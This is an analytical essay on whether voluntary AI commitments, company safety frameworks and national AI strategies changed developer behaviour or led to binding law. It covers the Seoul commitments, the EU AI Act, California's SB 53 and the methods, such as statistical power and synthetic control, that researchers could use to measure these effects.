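Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text, such as "limiting access to model weights to those whose job function requires it". They then searched, partly with an AI search tool, for documents that each company had published about itself by the end of 2024. A company earned a point for each indicator that these documents showed it had met.

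The average company earned 53% of the points. OpenAI came first with 83% (25 of 30) and Apple last with 13% (4 of 30). Scores also varied widely between commitments:

| What the companies promised | Average score |
|---|---|
| Make AI-generated images and audio traceable | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and risks | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information about risks with other companies and governments | 53% |
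| Attack their own models to find dangers (red-teaming) | 35% |
| Use AI on society's greatest challenges and help the public understand it | 35% |
| Reward outsiders for reporting flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights from theft | 17% or 23% |

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. The paper gives two average scores for protecting them, 23% and 17%, because it scores Palantir, a data-analysis company, inconsistently. Palantir gets full marks for security in the tables, which produces the higher average, but the text lists it among 11 companies with no points.

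The highest figure, 92%, is also misleading. Eight of the companies make no image or audio models, so they got full marks for labelling such content. Leaving out those 32 scoring decisions lowers the overall average from 53% to 50%.

The scoring was fairly difficult. Two researchers scored everything separately and agreed on 75.6% of the decisions before the team settled the rest. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but if both scorers awarded points about as often as the final scores do, Cohen's kappa would be only about 0.51, compared with 0.73 for the coders of the American school guidance. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments, one of which includes "protecting children". Meta got that point for working with two child-safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that the encryption on its platforms prevents child sexual exploitation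 from being detected.

### Why the scores don't measure an effect

The scores show how much of their promises the companies visibly carried out, whatever their reasons. They do not show what the companies would have done without the commitments, because Wang and colleagues did not score the companies as they were before July 2023 or any company that never signed.

Some of the points may be for actions that came before the commitments. The researchers asked their search tool what each company had done "since the beginning of 2023", about half a year before the first signatures, so a red-teaming report from March 2023 could earn the same point as one from 2024. Anthropic has full marks for red-teaming, but it had already described such work in 2022, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025).

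Companies scored highest on commitments that already suited their interests. All 16 reported what their models can do, which also serves as advertising. Only two had publicly documented giving their trust and safety teams real resources or authority, and none earned the point for helping citizens understand AI.

The scores set a rough upper limit on the effect. In 224 of the 480 decisions, the researchers found no adequate public evidence that the company had kept its promise, so there is no visible action that the commitment could have caused. The limit is rough because companies may have acted without disclosing it. Only one of the eight commitments involves publishing anything, and a company that guards its model weights well has good reason not to explain how.

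Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while those that signed in September averaged 45%. Having two extra months is unlikely to explain the 24-point gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better.

Inflection AI's score supports this. The company signed on the same day as OpenAI but scored 37%, the same as Adobe and Stability AI, which signed in September. The other six July signatories are the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, and they have the six highest scores. The forum publishes reports partly to help its members meet voluntary commitments, so it may have helped them comply. But its members are also large developers that publish a lot about safety, which could explain their high scores without the forum's help.

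One of the more plausible effects of the commitments is on information sharing with the government. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for this, for agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. The government created the institute after the first companies signed the commitments, so these agreements weren't possible before then. But the two companies may have wanted to work with the institute for other reasons, such as its national security expertise.

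### A promise with a deadline

The Seoul commitments are better suited to process tracing because the companies that signed them agreed to publish a specific document by a specific date. In May 2024, at a summit hosted by Britain and South Korea, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more have joined since. The document is a safety framework, which explains how a company will test its most advanced models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them.

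According to the law firm Freshfields, each framework had to set the thresholds at which the company would consider a risk "intolerable", and the details were due before the next summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The signatories also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, tracks the frameworks. The table combines several METR publications, including *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and the version history in *Published company policies*. It also includes later evidence from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers nine companies up to 3 June 2026.

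| Signatory | First safety framework | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Version 3.4, later than May 2026 |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Version 2 by December 2025 |
| Google | May 2024, days before the summit | Version 3.0 by December 2025 |
| Meta | After the summit, by March 2025 | New version by June 2026 |
| xAI | Draft by March 2025 | Final version published in August 2025 |
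| Amazon, Cohere, G42, Microsoft, Naver | After the summit, by March 2025 | In place in December 2025 |
| Magic, Nvidia (joined later) | After the summit, by March 2025 | In place in December 2025 |
| IBM | None, only a summary of its existing AI governance | Same in December 2025 |
| Samsung | None of the promised kind, only a framework for AI on its devices | Same in December 2025 |
| Mistral, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | None | None by June 2026 |
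| Inflection AI, Technology Innovation Institute | None | None by December 2025 |
| 01.AI, MiniMax (joined later) | None | None by December 2025 |

By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) counts the other eight as having broken their promise, including all three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI). METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* treats two of those eight, IBM and Samsung, separately because they did publish something, so a more generous count would be 14 of 20.

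The first three frameworks predate the commitments, so the commitments can't have caused them. Google's is a partial exception because it came out only days before the summit, when the company had presumably seen a draft of the text. The other 17 signatories had no framework at the time of the summit, and nine of them had published one by March 2025.

Many of the nine seem to have published close to the deadline. Shortly before the Paris summit, Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, named only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as having frontier safety policies. In March, METR (2025) added nine more companies to its analysis. Pistillo may have left out some smaller companies, but several frameworks came out in the week of the summit.

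Extending the earlier pace gives a crude estimate of how many frameworks would have appeared without the commitments. Three appeared in the eight months up to the Seoul summit, so about four more would have appeared in the following ten months. Nine did, so by this estimate the commitments led to about five of them. But new practices often spread slowly at first and then faster, so more than four might have appeared anyway.

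### Three explanations for the nine frameworks

If the deadline caused the cluster, signatories without a framework should have published one just before it, and most of the nine seem to have done so. But two other explanations could account for some of this evidence.

| Explanation | Traces to expect | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The Seoul commitments | A cluster of first frameworks just before the Paris summit | Nine new frameworks by March 2025, several in the week of the summit |
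| Imitation of the leaders and of METR's proposal | A gradual spread that began before Seoul and also reached companies that never signed | Three frameworks before the commitments, but almost none from companies that never signed |
| Expected law | Publication close to legal deadlines, led by the companies most exposed to the law | Little sign of this in February 2025, more from August 2025 |

METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and Anthropic worked with METR on the first one. The Seoul text calls for much the same things: thresholds, safeguards for each threshold, and a halt if the safeguards fail. It therefore largely codifies what three companies had already published. But it also asked 13 other companies to publish such policies by a fixed date, and four more joined later.

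Those companies might have published frameworks by copying the leaders, even without the commitments. But if imitation were enough, some companies outside the agreement should have published frameworks too, and all 12 companies on METR's list are signatories. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a company that already planned to publish had little to lose by signing. The UK government last added names to its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit began.

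At least one developer that never signed the agreement has published a similar document. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a risk management framework with "yellow lines" that give early warning and "red lines" that mark unacceptable risk. They wrote it as a model for other developers, and it shows that such frameworks could spread without the commitments.

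Expected law is a serious rival explanation because legislation was already in preparation. Pistillo points out that, before the Paris summit, a draft of the EU's code of practice already asked developers to adopt a safety and security framework. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, describe how the British government elected in 2024 had promised to regulate the development of the most advanced AI, though it had not yet done so when they wrote.

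But the EU's duties for these developers began only in August 2025, so a company preparing for them could have waited another six months. The EU's code also asks companies to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, not to publish them. Expected EU law therefore explains why a company would write a framework better than why it would publish one. Mistral, a French company, has signed the code and is more exposed to EU law than most, yet it had published no framework by June 2026, though it may have an unpublished one.

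Legal requirements explain later changes better than voluntary commitments do. xAI published the final version of its safety framework in August 2025, the month the EU's legal duties for AI developers began. Anthropic published a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework" in December 2025, a few weeks before a California law requiring such frameworks took effect. The Future of Life Institute links the fuller frameworks of 2026 to approaching legal deadlines in the EU and the United States.

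Most likely, the leaders and METR supplied the idea, and the Seoul deadline made several other companies publish sooner than they otherwise would have. Meta fits this account well. It had no framework before Seoul, published one by March 2025, and later declined to sign the EU's code, so it probably wasn't motivated by eagerness to comply with the EU. The evidence for all nine is still circumstantial. No published study appears to have used the companies' internal drafts or minutes, which could show whether staff were working towards the Paris date.

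### What the frameworks commit companies to

A company can meet a deadline by publishing a document with little in it. METR checked which common elements each of the 12 frameworks contained in December 2025. Nine set capability thresholds, meaning abilities at which a model would become dangerous without new safeguards. Nine gave conditions for stopping a model's release, and eight for stopping its development.

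Only six frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft, had all three. Three of these companies had published theirs before the summit, so by this measure the commitments could have led to at most three complete frameworks. The measure may be too strict, since the Seoul text also let companies define thresholds in other ways.

Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the non-profit SaferAI, assessed the 12 frameworks in more detail, using 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary provision. The criteria covered four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

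| Company | Overall score | Framework before the Seoul summit? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | Yes |
| OpenAI | 33% | Yes |
| G42 | 24% | No |
| Meta | 21% | No |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | Yes |
| Microsoft | 18% | No |
| Amazon | 18% | No |
| xAI | 16% | No |
| Nvidia | 16% | No |
| Magic | 11% | No |
| Naver | 10% | No |
| Cohere | 8% | No |

The median is 18%. The three companies that published before the summit average 29%, and the nine that followed average 16%. The first three had more time to revise their frameworks and have more staff working on safety. Still, the gap suggests that if the commitments worked, they mostly produced weaker versions of what the first three already had.

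These low scores partly reflect an ambitious standard. Stelling and colleagues chose criteria from industries with decades of experience, and they acknowledge that AI companies could hardly meet them all yet. To find out what is already feasible, they took the best score that any company achieved on each criterion. A company that matched all of these would score 54%, three times the median. For governance, which includes audits and clear responsibility for decisions, it would score 75%, compared with a median of 20%.

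Signatories to the Seoul text made a central promise to set thresholds for intolerable risk, but this is among the areas where companies scored lowest. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many frameworks use words like "severe" without a way to measure them, so outsiders often can't tell whether a company has crossed its own threshold.

G42's third place needs a caveat because SaferAI helped write its framework, as the researchers disclose. The scores also cover only documents, and a company may do more or less than its framework describes. xAI released its model Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card (a report on a model's tests and limits), although it had promised in its draft framework to share evaluation results. The final version, published the next month, omitted the draft's specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 had exceeded in tests of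 hacking ability.

### Signatories and non-signatories

Comparing signatories with companies that never signed would come closest to showing what companies would have done without the commitments. The Future of Life Institute's index allows a very small comparison of this kind, because two of its nine companies, DeepSeek and Alibaba, did not sign the Seoul commitments. A panel of independent experts graded the companies' safety frameworks from A to F.

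| Company | Signed in Seoul? | Framework published by June 2026? | Grade for safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | C- |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | D |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | D- |
| Mistral | Yes | No | F |
| Alibaba | No | No | D- |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F |

Signatories are more likely than non-signatories to have a framework, but this is almost no evidence that signing matters. Five of the seven signatories have one and neither of the two non-signatories does, but three of those five had theirs before the summit, so a fair comparison excludes them. Of the remaining six companies, only Meta and xAI published a framework, and both had signed. If signing made no difference, the chance that both would be among the four signatories is 4/6 × 3/5, or 40%.

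Country also complicates the comparison between signatories and non-signatories, because both non-signatories are Chinese and Chinese developers work under different rules and expectations. None of the three Chinese signatories published a framework either, so signing made no visible difference among Chinese companies. Z.ai, which signed, has the same grade as Alibaba, which did not.

The non-signatories had also made similar promises elsewhere. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments under a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to test their models for safety before release, but not to publish a Seoul-style framework. Zhang and colleagues cite a Concordia AI survey which found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published risk evaluation results. If the Chinese commitments changed what Alibaba and DeepSeek did, comparing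 signatories with non-signatories understates the effect of signing such commitments in general.

The Future of Life Institute's grades are not independent of the SaferAI scores, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence. Reviewers also gave companies some credit for signing commitments, so the grades are a poor measure of whether signing changed anything.

### Do the promises hold when they become costly?

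Besides citing the nine new frameworks, supporters of voluntary commitments can argue that publishing promises lets outsiders check them. Stelling and colleagues, for example, could criticise xAI over Grok 4 because xAI had put its intentions in writing. Companies can also see from rivals' frameworks what is possible, and they can't easily call a safeguard impractical when a rival has promised it. Anthropic and Meta told the Future of Life Institute that they had put most of their frameworks into practice, though nobody outside the companies has verified this.

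Sceptics can answer that publishing a document takes little effort, so it is weak evidence of how a company will behave when safety conflicts with its business. The most demanding promise in the Seoul text is to stop developing or releasing a model that the company can't make safe enough. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its framework's commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do.

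Changing a framework does not always break a promise, since METR found that all 12 companies had said they would update theirs as they learned more. But companies seldom explain why they weakened a commitment, according to Stelling and colleagues, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has learned something or is retreating. All three companies whose frameworks predated the Seoul text were among those that retreated, so the commitments did not preserve even the existing practice that they put in writing.

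Anthropic justified its change by pointing to a collective action problem, in which a company that pauses alone falls behind its rivals. Although every signatory had promised to stop under similar conditions, Anthropic had little reason to expect its competitors to do so, because each company set its own thresholds and the text has no penalty for ignoring them.

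## Do non-binding documents lead to binding law?

A promise that companies can drop when it becomes costly may still matter if a legislature later makes it a legal duty. National strategies could work in the same slow way, through a statute that comes years afterwards. The EU looks like the clearest example, since it published a strategy in 2018 and ethics guidelines in 2019 and had a binding AI Act by 2024. But that order of events fits three different claims:

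- The document caused the law, which would otherwise have come much later, looked very different or not come at all.
- The document was the first step of a law that officials already meant to write.
- The document and the law were both responses to the same pressure, such as public alarm about a new product.

### From the 2018 strategy to the 2024 Act

European politicians asked for legislation before the EU had a strategy. In February 2017 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on robotics that pressed the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, to draft a law. That October the European Council, the heads of the national governments, called for urgency on AI and other emerging trends.

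*What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) recounts that 25 European countries signed a declaration of cooperation on AI in 2018. The European Commission published its strategy that April, and one of its three aims was an appropriate ethical and legal framework. In June it appointed an expert group of 52 people. *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019) describes the group as part of the strategy, tasked with writing ethics guidelines and recommending policies and investments. The group circulated a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments, and published the final guidelines on 8 April 2019.

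Three months later Ursula von der Leyen, then a candidate for Commission president, promised legislation on the "human and ethical implications" of AI. The Commission published a consultation paper in February 2020 and received 1,215 responses. It proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, the EU's institutions agreed on a text in December 2023, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. The Act binds companies directly in every member state.

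The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (2021), which accompanied the AI Act proposal, gives the official reasons for legislating. It cites von der Leyen's promise and repeated requests from the Parliament and the European Council. It also gives an economic reason, that some member states were already considering national rules that could have split the EU's single market. The memorandum cites the expert group's guidelines as a source for the law's content, not as a reason to legislate.

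### What the Act took from the guidelines

There is strong evidence that the EU's non-binding ethics guidelines shaped the content of its AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum*, the requirements for high-risk AI systems (those used in areas such as hiring or policing) were "derived from the Ethics Guidelines" after more than 350 organisations had tried them out. *Recital 27* of the final Act also mentions the guidelines by name. Comparing the guidelines' requirements with the Act's shows how much carried over.

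| Principle in the 2019 guidelines | Duty for high-risk systems in the 2021 proposal |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Human oversight |
| Technical robustness and safety | Accuracy, robustness and security |
| Privacy and data governance | Data governance |
| Transparency | Transparency and information for users |
| Accountability | Documentation and record-keeping, a partial match |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | No separate duty, but checks for bias in the data |
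| Societal and environmental well-being | None, left to voluntary codes |

Pasqua concludes from this kind of resemblance, in *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance*, that ideas "incubated in soft law directly informed binding regulations". That is fair for most of the rows above, but the guidelines don't explain the Act's structure. The idea of sorting AI uses by risk came from the 2020 consultation paper, and the Act's pre-sale checks resemble those in the EU's existing safety rules for toys and machinery. Ethical principles rarely include procedures, and the AI principles of the time had nothing like the Act's duty to run a risk management system throughout a product's life.

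The guidelines partly codified existing principles. The Commission acknowledged in the same memorandum that many private and public bodies had already published similar principles, and that "many diligent operators" already met the proposed requirements. Engineers at the IEEE, a professional association, had begun work on the ethics of autonomous systems in 2015, and a group of AI researchers published the Asilomar principles in 2017. International lawyers call it norm diffusion when norms become established outside formal lawmaking and domestic legislatures then adopt them. In this case the norms entered EU law without a treaty. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which binds countries that ratify it, opened for signature in September 2024, a month after the Act entered into force.

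### A definition copied almost word for word

The best example of a textual trace in the Act comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, rather than from the guidelines. In 2021 the Commission defined AI partly by listing programming techniques. The final Act has no such list, and its definition closely follows one that the OECD revised in November 2023. Both describe an AI system as one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) presents supplying vocabulary for binding laws as one of the main uses of soft law.

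Two groups of drafters are unlikely to have written that phrase independently, so one probably borrowed it from the other. Which one borrowed it is less certain than the dates suggest. The OECD revised its definition about a month before the EU's institutions agreed on the Act, but negotiations were already under way and most EU countries belong to the OECD, so European officials may have helped write the words they later adopted.

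Even if all the borrowing ran from the OECD to the EU, it would not show that the OECD caused the law. The Commission had proposed the Act more than two years earlier with a different definition. A legislature that has already decided to act will take good wording from any source, so copied wording shows only where the law's text came from.

### Would the EU have legislated anyway?

To choose between the three claims, a researcher needs evidence from before the document appeared and evidence from places that had no such document.

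| Claim | Evidence that would support it | What happened in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| The document caused the law | No plan to legislate before it, and officials who changed their minds after reading it | Parliament had asked for a law in 2017, but von der Leyen's promise came just after the guidelines |
| The document was a first step | Earlier papers that announce a law, and the same officials working on both | The 2018 strategy aimed at a legal framework, and the Commission ran every stage |
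| Both answered the same pressure | Similar laws in places without the document, and parts of the law that the document never mentions | Member states were considering their own rules, and the Act gained rules on general-purpose models |

The record fits the second claim best for the 2018 strategy. The fit is more doubtful for the guidelines, because in 2019 a law was not the obvious next step. The European Commission presented them as something to test in practice, and Inside Privacy's *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* found it unclear whether the expert group wanted further regulation. Some people feared that the guidelines would take the place of a law. In AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines*, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the group, complains that politicians sometimes use ethics as a substitute for regulation. The Commission proposed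 the AI Act in 2021, with a ban on some uses such as social scoring, and the Act entered into force in 2024. The guidelines therefore did not prevent a law, though they may have delayed one.

The third claim explains some of the Act better than the other two. The 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose AI models, and the EU's institutions added them after ChatGPT's release. The release also had effects well beyond the EU. According to *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), soft law dominated AI governance until generative AI spread at the end of 2022. ChatGPT came too late to explain why the Commission proposed a law in April 2021, but it probably explains why the final law covers developers of large models.

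Ronit Justo-Hanani's *The politics of Artificial Intelligence regulation and governance reform in the European Union* (2022) uses process tracing to compare three explanations for the reform: global economic competition, the EU's institutional structure, and the preferences of domestic actors. Justo-Hanani concludes that all three drove the reform and together account for its stages, from defining the problem to deciding on a text. This is plausible, but the test didn't rule out any of the explanations. None of them is about the effect of non-binding documents as such, so the study doesn't settle whether the guidelines mattered.

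Regine Paul's study, introduced in the University of Bergen's *New article by Regine Paul explains drivers of EU’s landmark AI Act*, draws on policy documents and interviews with experts from the Commission and the expert group. Paul argues that dividing AI by risk helped the Commission build a common European market with a reputation for trustworthy AI. Competition and market-building were reasons to legislate even without the guidelines, so the EU would probably have passed some AI law anyway. The guidelines seem to have shaped what that law required of high-risk systems. Internal Commission papers from early 2019 could overturn this reading, for example by showing that officials had ruled out a general AI law until the guidelines appeared.

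### From company promises to California's SB 53

The route to law that began with companies started with the safety frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google published in 2023 and 2024. In Seoul in May 2024, governments turned the idea into a collective promise. Two instruments then attached legal consequences to it.

The EU's voluntary code of practice of July 2025 is on the border between soft and binding law, because a developer that signs it can use it to show compliance with the AI Act's binding duties. Schwab and colleagues sorted AI rules by legal form and included a voluntary code only if following it creates a formal presumption that the developer meets a legal duty already in force.

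The second is SB 53, a California law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and that took effect in January 2026. Its main duty requires developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state can fine them up to $1 million for a violation. Developers can still choose much of what their frameworks contain, but unlike the promises companies made in Seoul, the published frameworks are legally enforceable.

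The publication duty probably did not come from the EU. UC Davis' *How Does Presidential Order on AI Regulation Affect States?* points out that the AI Act doesn't require developers to disclose their security protocols to the public. The Seoul commitments did ask for publication, as did an expert group that Newsom appointed in 2024, which also recommended more transparency. UC Davis also cites a Politico report that the bill came out of months of intense discussions with companies including Meta, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies therefore influenced the law both by showing that such frameworks were feasible and by negotiating over the text.

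An earlier bill helps to separate why California has the law from why the law says what it does. In February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit, State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have made developers of very large models write and follow a safety protocol. The Seoul commitments can't have given him the idea, and only Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks at the time. The bill would also have required outside audits and the ability to shut a model down completely. The legislature passed it, but Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, became law without the audit and shutdown requirements.

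The version that became law was much closer to what leading companies already did. This suggests that voluntary practice can determine how much a legislature can require, but two bills are too few to establish this. The governor also had other objections to SB 1047, including its focus on model size, and the companies' lobbying might have produced the same compromise even if no framework had existed.

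Voluntary practice influenced binding law, but the law also influenced companies, since developers expanded their frameworks as the European and Californian deadlines approached.

The same threshold, 10²⁶ computing operations, appears in several AI rules, but this does not show that non-binding documents lead to binding law. It first became prominent in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which told developers to report on models trained with more computing power than that. It then appeared in SB 1047 and SB 53, and *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) finds it in South Korea's rules for high-performance AI. Drafters who wanted to cover only the next generation of models could have chosen it independently, because it is a round number and in 2023 was just above the computing power used to train the largest known models. Even a proven link would be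 from one binding instrument to another, because the executive order's reporting duties were binding.

### The laws that never passed

All of these histories start from a law and work back to the non-binding documents that came before it, so every document they study will seem to have led to a law. Researchers call this selecting cases by their outcome, and it is the most common design fault in research on this question.

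Suppose seven of eight countries with an AI law had a strategy first, and seven of eight similar countries without a law also had a strategy. Then seven of the 14 countries with a strategy passed a law, as did one of the two without a strategy. Both rates are half, so in this example a strategy makes no difference to the chance of a law. A researcher who looked only at the countries with laws could not have found this out.

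*Artificial intelligence policy worldwide* (Hilliard, Gulley and colleagues, 2026) compares the requirements of AI laws in the EU, Britain, China, Brazil, Russia and the United States, chosen because they have introduced the most such laws, and adds South Korea. The comparison is useful for learning what AI laws require, but it can't show why other countries have none.

Cullen International's *Global trends in AI* (2022), which started from economies rather than laws, gives a different impression. In February 2022, 11 of the 12 economies it covered had a strategy, with South Africa the exception. Only four of those 11 (Brazil, the EU, Britain and the United States) had proposals for legal changes to deal with AI. By mid-2025, only the EU's had become a comprehensive AI law. Brazil's main bill, introduced in 2023, was still under discussion then, according to the University of Zurich's *AI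 Policy*.

The table below adds cases that a study of laws alone would leave out. They illustrate the possible combinations but are not a random sample, so they can't show how common each combination is.

| Country | National AI strategy | AI law by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | December 2019 | AI Basic Act, passed in December 2024 and in force since January 2026 |
| Japan | 2019 | An act to promote AI, passed in 2025, with no penalties for developers |
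| India | June 2018 | None |
| Canada | March 2017 | None. A bill of June 2022 lapsed in January 2025 |
| United Kingdom | September 2021 | None, although the government elected in 2024 promised one |
| Peru | Only a draft, from 2021, when the law passed | Law 31814 of July 2023, with detailed regulations in September 2025 |
| Tuvalu | None | None |

India has had an AI strategy for more than eight years without passing an AI statute, longer than the EU took to get from its strategy to its AI Act. Pasqua describes India as still relying on the 2018 strategy and other voluntary frameworks. India has binding rules on personal data, so developers there can still face legal duties without an AI law.

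Canada is the most useful case because it had the earliest strategy and came close to having a law. Its 2017 strategy was mainly a research programme, and in 2022 the government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of a larger bill on privacy. The bill lapsed when the prime minister suspended Parliament in January 2025. If it had passed, it would have been easy to claim that the strategy led to the law, even though the evidence of the strategy's influence would have been the same as it is now.

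A country can evidently pass an AI law without first adopting a national strategy. Peru's Congress passed a law to promote AI while the government's strategy was still a draft. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) records that the regulations for carrying out the law followed in September 2025.

The answer also depends on what researchers count as a law. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) scores countries separately for binding duties on general-purpose, generative or frontier models and for legislation that is pending or imposes no duties, such as a promotion act. This puts Japan's act and South Korea's in different categories. A researcher who counted both as "AI laws" would overstate how often strategies precede rules that developers must obey.

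Strategies can also come before attempts to reduce regulation. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opposed burdensome state rules, and in December President Trump signed an order telling officials to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws. But the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* notes that the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The vote came weeks before the plan, so the plan recorded an aim that some politicians already had, much as the EU's 2018 strategy did.

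### How long does a strategy take to become a law?

No published study appears to model the time from a national strategy to an AI statute. The closest is *Investigating the politics and content of US state artificial intelligence legislation*, which follows the 50 US states since 2018 and tests whether economic, political and diffusion-related factors explain which states adopted AI laws. It includes states that passed none, so it avoids selecting cases by outcome. But all 50 states have the same national strategy at any given time, so comparing them can't show the strategy's effect.

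Studying bills as well as laws helps for the same reason. Failed bills such as SB 1047 can then count as evidence. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2026), a civil rights organisation, used topic models to find the themes of AI bills across the United States and computational tools to trace the spread of text between them.

One difficulty for cross-country studies is that there are few independent laws. Comparitech's *AI legislation* counts 33 countries with national AI legislation, including EU members because the AI Act binds them. If that total includes all 27 members, only six of the countries are outside the EU. A model that treated the 27 as separate successes would count one EU decision 27 times, and would attribute the law to each member state's strategy even though its own parliament never had to pass it.

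## What would a stronger test look like?

Studies of developers, like studies of AI laws, have few independent cases. Before collecting data, researchers can calculate how much they could learn from those cases.

### What 40 countries can show

Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect that really exists. Suppose 20 countries publish an AI strategy, 20 others don't, and a researcher compares how much AI patenting grew in each group. Growth varies between countries for many reasons that have nothing to do with strategies. Assume that this variation has a standard deviation of 0.25 on the logarithmic scale. About two thirds of countries would then end up with between 22% fewer and 28% more patents than average growth would have given them. The smallest effect that the study could reliably detect is:

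2.8 × 0.25 × √(1/20 + 1/20) = 0.22

This is a rise of about 25%. The part of the formula after 2.8 is the standard error, 0.079, which is how far chance typically pushes the estimate from the true effect. An estimate is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly that large, the estimate would fall short half the time. For the study to detect the effect 80% of the time, the usual target, the true effect must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total.

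| True effect on patenting | Chance that 20 against 20 countries gives a significant result | Countries needed in each group for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| +25% | About 80% | 20 |
| +10% | 23% | 108 |
| +5% | 9% | About 410 |

Few people would expect a strategy to raise patenting by 25%, and detecting even a 10% effect would take more countries than exist. Small studies also exaggerate the effects they find. In this example, an estimated rise has to reach about 17% to be significant, so if the true effect is 5%, every significant estimate of a rise is more than three times the true effect. A finding of "no significant effect" from 40 countries is just as unhelpful, because the strategies could still have worked fairly well.

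A more precise comparison would let researchers detect smaller effects. If they could halve the unexplained variation, the smallest detectable effect would fall to about 12%. Adding more inventors from the same 40 countries would hardly help.

### A blended comparison country

Synthetic control is a way to get a closer comparison, and it works even when only one country adopts a policy. Researchers take a pool of "donor" countries without the policy and give each a weight. No weight can be negative, and together they add up to 1. The researchers choose the weights so that the blend resembled the adopting country as closely as possible before the policy. Afterwards, the blend serves as the counterfactual:

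effect in a given year = *Y* − (*w*₁*Y*₁ + *w*₂*Y*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*Y*ₙ)

Here *Y* is the adopter's outcome, and each donor's outcome is multiplied by its weight.

Several researchers have studied the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which has limited how companies use personal data since May 2018. The GDPR is binding, so these studies can't show what a non-binding strategy does. But the researchers face the same difficulty as those who study one country's strategy, because the EU is a single adopter.

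*Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026) compares the EU with a synthetic EU that is 70% United States and 30% Japan. After 2018, the share of patents in privacy technology was 4.6 percentage points lower in the real EU than in the blend. To judge whether this could be chance, the study used a placebo test, repeating the analysis on each of the 11 candidates for the blend as if it had adopted the GDPR. The EU's gap ranked third of the 12, a *p*-value of 3/12, or 0.25. Even if the EU had ranked first, the *p*-value would have been 1/12, or about 0.08, so the test could not have given a result significant at the 5% level.

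A master's thesis by Desmet (2025), *The effect of the GDPR on AI innovation*, used nine donors and 19 outcomes from 2014 to 2020. Seven of the ten direct measures of AI activity were higher in the EU than in the blend, including AI patents, which were higher by about 1.3 per million people. AI publications were lower by 1.6 per million people, and investment in AI start-ups was also lower. Desmet concludes that most effects were not significant but calls a few "highly significant". The test can't support that description, because with nine donors and one placebo result for each, the lowest possible *p*-value is 10%.

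One of those few results also shows why placebo dates are useful. On Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, people in the EU answered about five more AI questions per million people from outside the EU than the blend would predict. When Desmet moved the start of the analysis back to 2016, two years before the GDPR took effect, the rise had already begun.

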